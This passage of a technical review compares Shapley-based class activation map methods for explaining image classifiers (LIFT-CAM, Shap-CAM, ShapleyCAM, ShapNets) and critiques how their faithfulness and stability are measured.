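| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |

The numbers are cosine similarities. Ablation-CAM removes one channel at a time from the full set and records how much the score drops. Its results are close to an average over all orders, which suggests that interactions between VGG16's channels do not greatly change their relative importance. LIFT-CAM is slightly closer to that average. It is also much faster, because Ablation-CAM has to run the later layers once for every channel.

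To test the maps themselves, Jung and Oh multiplied each image by its map, which darkens the parts with low values, and ran the network on the result. On ImageNet, the predicted probability dropped by an average of 29.2% for LIFT-CAM and 31.9% for Grad-CAM. Sampling a single random order of the channels, which gives a very noisy estimate, did slightly better than LIFT-CAM there, with a drop of 28.2%, but worse on the other two datasets.

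### Shap-CAM: positions as players

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Shap-CAM*, again treat positions as players. They replace a removed position with the average value of the feature map and use the probability of the class as the value function. They sample 10,000 orders of the positions. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, so each image needs about 2 million runs of the layers that follow. Jung and Oh use nearly the same name, SHAP-CAM, for their method of sampling channels.

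If a network uses global average pooling and each removed position is replaced with its channel's average, the Shapley values add up to zero. Replacing every position this way leaves the channel means unchanged, so the network's output is the same for the empty coalition as for the full one, and by efficiency the values sum to the difference between the two. The map can still show which positions have more evidence than average, but not how much evidence there is in total. Zheng and colleagues included ResNet-18, which has this structure, in one of their tests.

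On 2,000 ImageNet images, masking the image with the Shap-CAM map reduced VGG16's confidence by an average of 28.0%, compared with 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. A second test measured how much of the map falls inside a box around the object. Shap-CAM scored only slightly higher than Grad-CAM, with 40.5% compared with 40.0% on VGG16 and 41.3% compared with 40.9% on ResNet-18.

Zheng and colleagues also used Shap-CAM maps to train a small network to imitate a larger one on CIFAR-10. Penalizing differences between the two networks' maps reduced the small network's error from 6.78% to 6.69%. When they also used ordinary imitation training, the penalty reduced the error from 5.68% to 5.37%. They don't report how much these figures vary between training runs, so the smaller gain in particular could be due to chance.

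### ShapleyCAM: using curvature

Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, avoids sampling by approximating the network near the full feature map. Let $X$ be the list of all activations and $X_p$ the same list with all positions except $p$ set to zero. If the later layers are roughly linear around $X$, the Shapley value of $p$ is approximately $\nabla y\cdot X_p$, the gradient multiplied by the activations. The existing method HiResCAM computes exactly this map. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in each channel before multiplying. The two methods agree when global average pooling follows the feature map, because the gradient within each channel is then the same at every position.

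A linear approximation has no interactions, so Cai adds a second-order term using the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives:

$$\phi_p \approx \nabla y\cdot X_p-\tfrac12\,X^\top H X_p$$

If the output is the product of two activations that both equal 1, the gradient gives each position 1, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1. The second term subtracts 1/2 from each, leaving 1/2, which is the exact Shapley value. The formula is exact for any function with only linear and quadratic terms.

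The second term corrects for curvature, which ReLU units lack because they are piecewise linear. For the earlier rectifier example, $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$ with input (2, 1), the formula gives 2 and 1, while the exact values are 1.5 and 0.5. If a network's later layers contain only linear operations, ReLUs and max pooling, the Hessian of the raw score is zero almost everywhere, so ShapleyCAM would make no correction.

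The correction comes instead from Cai's value function, ReST, which adds the logarithm of the class's probability to its raw score. Cai chose this function because a map for the raw score can highlight other objects. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the dog when it explained the score for "tiger cat". A map for the probability did not highlight the dog, but such maps can vanish when the network is very confident. ResNet-18 classified one photograph as an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the gradients were too small to produce a useful map.

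The sum is exact for the raw score but only approximate for ReST, and the approximation can be poor for confident predictions. Suppose there are two classes, both with a score of 0 when every position is absent, and the full feature map raises the target class's score to 10. The logarithm of the target class's probability rises by 0.69, but the second-order formula accounts for only 0.003 of this. The total is still nearly right because the raw score contributes the correct 10.

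This may be why ShapleyCAM's gains are so small. Cai tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with eight convolutional networks and four Swin transformers. For ResNet-50, the main score was 78.77 for ShapleyCAM, 78.64 for Grad-CAM and 48.77 for a map that weights the channels at random. ShapleyCAM needs one more backward pass than Grad-CAM and took 40 minutes for the whole set, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM.

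When Cai explained an earlier layer of the Swin transformers, most CAM methods did no better than random weights. He suggests that simple polynomials may be unable to approximate the complicated attention layers that follow it.

The three methods differ in almost every choice that can affect a Shapley value:

| | LIFT-CAM | Shap-CAM | ShapleyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Channels | Positions | Positions |
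| Baseline | Zero | Average activation | Zero |
| Value function | Raw score | Probability | Raw score plus log probability |
| Approximation | DeepLIFT | Random orders | Gradient and Hessian |

### What the scores measure

All three studies rely mainly on faithfulness tests, which mask an image according to the map and record how the network's confidence changes. The results depend heavily on the details of the test. Grad-CAM's average drop for VGG16 on ImageNet was 47.8% in Zheng and colleagues' test, 31.9% in Jung and Oh's and 22.7% in Cai's. Zheng and colleagues limited how much of the image each map could highlight, and Cai used ReST, so scores can't be compared across studies.

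Neither Jung and Oh nor Zheng and colleagues measure stability. Jung and Oh repeated their sampling ten times in each setting, so they could have compared the maps from different runs, but they report only averages. Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter gradient-based maps without noticeably affecting accuracy. They suggest that Shap-CAM reduces this problem but do not test it against such an attack.

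Cai's tests include one measure related to stability, called coherency. Cai masks an image with its own map, computes a new map for the masked image, and correlates the two maps. The correlation $r$ is rescaled to $(r+1)/2$, so ShapleyCAM's coherency of 97.2% for ResNet-50 means a correlation of 0.94. But coherency tests only one kind of change, a mask that deliberately keeps what the first map highlighted. It doesn't measure how the maps change when the image shifts or the network is retrained.

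The main score is the harmonic mean of coherency, faithfulness (1 minus the average drop) and simplicity (higher for maps that highlight less). ShapleyCAM's small advantage for ResNet-50 comes mostly from simplicity. Its average drop was 13.85%, compared with 13.84% for Grad-CAM, so the masking test is no evidence that ShapleyCAM was better at finding the relevant regions.

Cai also warns that a useless method can do well on these measures. "Fake-CAM" weights nearly every pixel equally, whatever the network does, yet gets almost perfect scores for coherency and average drop.

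The best evidence about retraining comes from a study of 30 networks by Woerl and colleagues. Their results for top-layer Grad-CAM correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.9 between retrained networks, far higher than SHAP's. For the ResNets in the study, top-layer Grad-CAM should be close to an exact Shapley map of the last layer's positions. However, maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. Two maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75.

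### Exact values for very large units

The last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. CAM therefore produces 49 numbers, and interpolating them to 50,176 pixels creates the smooth edges in the final picture.

Enlarging the map also makes each number appear to describe the pixels underneath it, but a position responds to a much wider area. In VGG16, positions in the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart, but each can respond to a square of 196 × 196 pixels, which is most of the image. If a position is active because of a dog's ear 80 pixels to its left, CAM correctly credits the position, but the enlarged map highlights whatever is under it, which might be grass.

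Exactness is easier to achieve when the players are closer to the output, but the attribution then explains less of the network. In the extreme case, the class score could be the only player and receive all the credit. CAM is more useful than that, but it explains only the last step of the network. It doesn't show why the "ear" channel was active, or whether the channel responded to an ear at all.

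The class activation map (CAM) moves with the object only if the feature maps do. Apart from edge effects, shifting a photograph by 32 pixels shifts ResNet-50's last feature maps, and therefore the CAM, by one position. A one-pixel shift can change the activation values because of the downsampling that Azulay and Weiss identified.

### Maps that highlight what the network cannot see

Applying the CAM recipe where its conditions don't hold can cause a more basic error, in which the map highlights parts of the image that the network cannot use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested for this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by building networks that cannot use the bottom of the image and checking whether the maps highlighted it.

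This can happen in a network with one channel and two positions. Both activations are 3, and a linear layer weights the first by 2 and the second by 0. The score is 6, and the exact Shapley values are 6 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get 1 and produces the map 3, 3, so the unused position looks as important as the one that produced the whole score. LIFT-CAM would correctly give the channel a value of 6, but its map would be 18, 18. Both methods fail here because they use one coefficient for the whole channel.

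Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM makes this error in a simple network before training. The network has one convolution layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled feature maps to zero and draw all the other weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

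$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|m\|_2$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of a feature map, $h'\times w'$ is its size after pooling, and $\|m\|_2$ is the length of the vector of pixel values in the position's input patch. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network can't use.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because the average is positive only due to Grad-CAM's final step, which sets negative values to zero. Before that step, positive and negative values are equally likely in a random network, and the average is zero everywhere. The theorem also applies only before training, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work suggesting that networks often stay close to their initial weights.

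Their experiment with a trained network is more convincing. They removed VGG16's last max pooling layer, which left 14 × 14 feature maps, and permanently set the first dense layer's weights to zero for the bottom nine rows. After training on ImageNet, this network reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

The restriction removed 64% of the feature map but hid only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. The five remaining rows of the feature map lie over the top 80 rows of pixels but respond to the top 170.

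Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two test sets in which every image has one object in the visible part and another in the hidden part. STACK-MIX combines pairs of ImageNet photographs with the same label, and STACK-GEN uses images from a generative model. For each map, they divided the length of the vector of values in the hidden part by the length for the whole map. The average percentages appear in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version for the 2025 IJCAI conference:

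| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%. Most methods therefore favoured the visible part, but all except HiResCAM also highlighted pixels that could not have affected the prediction. Grad-CAM had passed a sanity check that compares maps before and after randomising a network's weights, so passing that check doesn't rule out this error.

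HiResCAM gets a perfect score of zero because it multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is zero at every position the network ignores. But its maps also show almost nothing for the pixels between rows 90 and 170, which can affect the network's output. The score measures only whether HiResCAM avoids the ignored part of the image, not whether it locates the evidence correctly in the rest.

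The study did not test the three Shapley-based methods, but their formulas show how they would behave on this network. Shap-CAM would give the unused positions zero, because they contribute nothing whatever order the positions are added in. Standard ShapleyCAM averages its coefficients over each channel, as Grad-CAM does, so it could highlight the hidden part. Cai defends the averaging by noting that individual gradients can be noisy, but also offers ShapleyCAM-H, which does not average and would give the unused positions zero.

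None of this affects CAM in a network with global average pooling and a linear output, where every position in a channel has the same weight.

### Building the network from Shapley values

Wang and colleagues aim for exact values for the original inputs instead of a late layer. Their Shapley Explanation Networks, or ShapNets, compute Shapley values as part of the prediction. The basic unit is a module that contains a small neural network $f$ with only a few inputs, usually two to four. For two inputs with baseline values $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first input's value is

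$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,r_2)-f(r_1,r_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(r_1,x_2)\big]$$

This takes four evaluations of $f$, and the same four also give $\phi_2$. The module passes on both values instead of the ordinary output of $f$.

A shallow ShapNet has one layer of modules, which together cover all the inputs and can overlap. Each input's attribution is the sum of its values from every module it belongs to, and the network's output is the sum of all the attributions. By linearity, these attributions are the exact Shapley values of the whole network, so they satisfy all of SHAP's properties.

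Shallow ShapNets remove estimation error, but inputs to the same module can still interact, so the attributions may not predict the output when a feature is missing. CAM's players, by contrast, do not interact.

A deep ShapNet feeds the values from one layer of modules into the next. This lets it represent interactions among many inputs, but it guarantees only local accuracy and missingness (here, that an input equal to its baseline gets an attribution of zero).

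To see how exactness is lost, suppose the baseline is zero and the first layer multiplies two inputs that both equal 1, then passes on their Shapley values, 1/2 and 1/2. The second layer doubles the first value and discards the second. The output is 1, all of it attributed to the first input. But the output would be 0 if either input were missing, so the true Shapley values are 1/2 each. The error arises because the second layer treats the two values as separate contributions, although each is nonzero only when both inputs are present. A similar error occurs in Deep SHAP when it passes shares backwards through a network.

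Wang and colleagues measured this error on a small dataset of yeast proteins with eight features, where they could compute the exact values. On their scale, where 0 is perfect, a trained deep ShapNet's own explanations had an average error of 0.050. On the same networks, the error was 0.307 for Deep SHAP and 0.015 for Kernel SHAP with only 77 samples. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the deep ShapNet's error was 0.017, lower than the 0.037 for Kernel SHAP with 77 samples.

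### ShapNets for images

For images, Wang and colleagues replace the multiplication inside each convolution with Shapley modules and return each result to its pixel. Each successive layer combines pixels that are further apart, with spacings of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 13, so the network can respond to larger patterns without shrinking its feature maps. The last layer has a value for every pixel and class, and the score for a class is the sum of its values over all pixels.

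This is the same final step as in CAM, with a sum instead of an average. The last layer's values are therefore exact Shapley values for the positions in that layer, but not for the original pixels. A deep ShapNet improves on CAM because its map has the full resolution of the image and always gives zero to a pixel equal to the baseline. If the modules share their weights across positions, as ordinary filters do, the map should also move with the image except near the edges, because it is one of the network's own feature maps.

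The choice of baseline still matters. Wang and colleagues set it to zero after normalising the images, which for MNIST is a dark grey at 13% of full brightness. Black background pixels therefore differ from the baseline and can receive positive or negative attributions.

The networks' accuracies were:

| Dataset | Deep ShapNet | Comparable convolutional network | Best published result at the time |
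|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.0% | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 80.0% | 99.7% |

The deep ShapNet is slightly more accurate on all three datasets than the comparable network, which has the same number of layers and channels. But the comparison favors the ShapNet, because it needs roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, the ShapNet makes about 60 times as many errors as the best network of the time. Much of that gap may come from larger models and better training methods, which the experiment did not try to match.

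In return, the explanation needs no extra computation after the prediction. For networks with 16 inputs, producing the prediction and the explanation together took less than half as long as running Deep SHAP on the same network, and about a thirtieth as long as Kernel SHAP with its default settings. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues compared Deep ShapNet's maps with those from five other methods, including Deep SHAP. Deep ShapNet did best at finding pixels whose removal changed the prediction, and second best at finding pixels that could be removed without much effect.

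Because the attributions are part of the network, training can also shape them directly. Wang and colleagues added penalties that favoured either a few large attributions or many small ones, and accuracy on the two small tabular datasets hardly changed. A similar penalty could help keep the maps the same under slight noise, or make them move with the object, as in the training methods for transformed images described earlier.

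Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of the small tabular datasets, using different random starts and subsets of the data, but did not test whether different training runs produce similar explanations. Comparing those networks' attributions for the same inputs would have been a simple first test.
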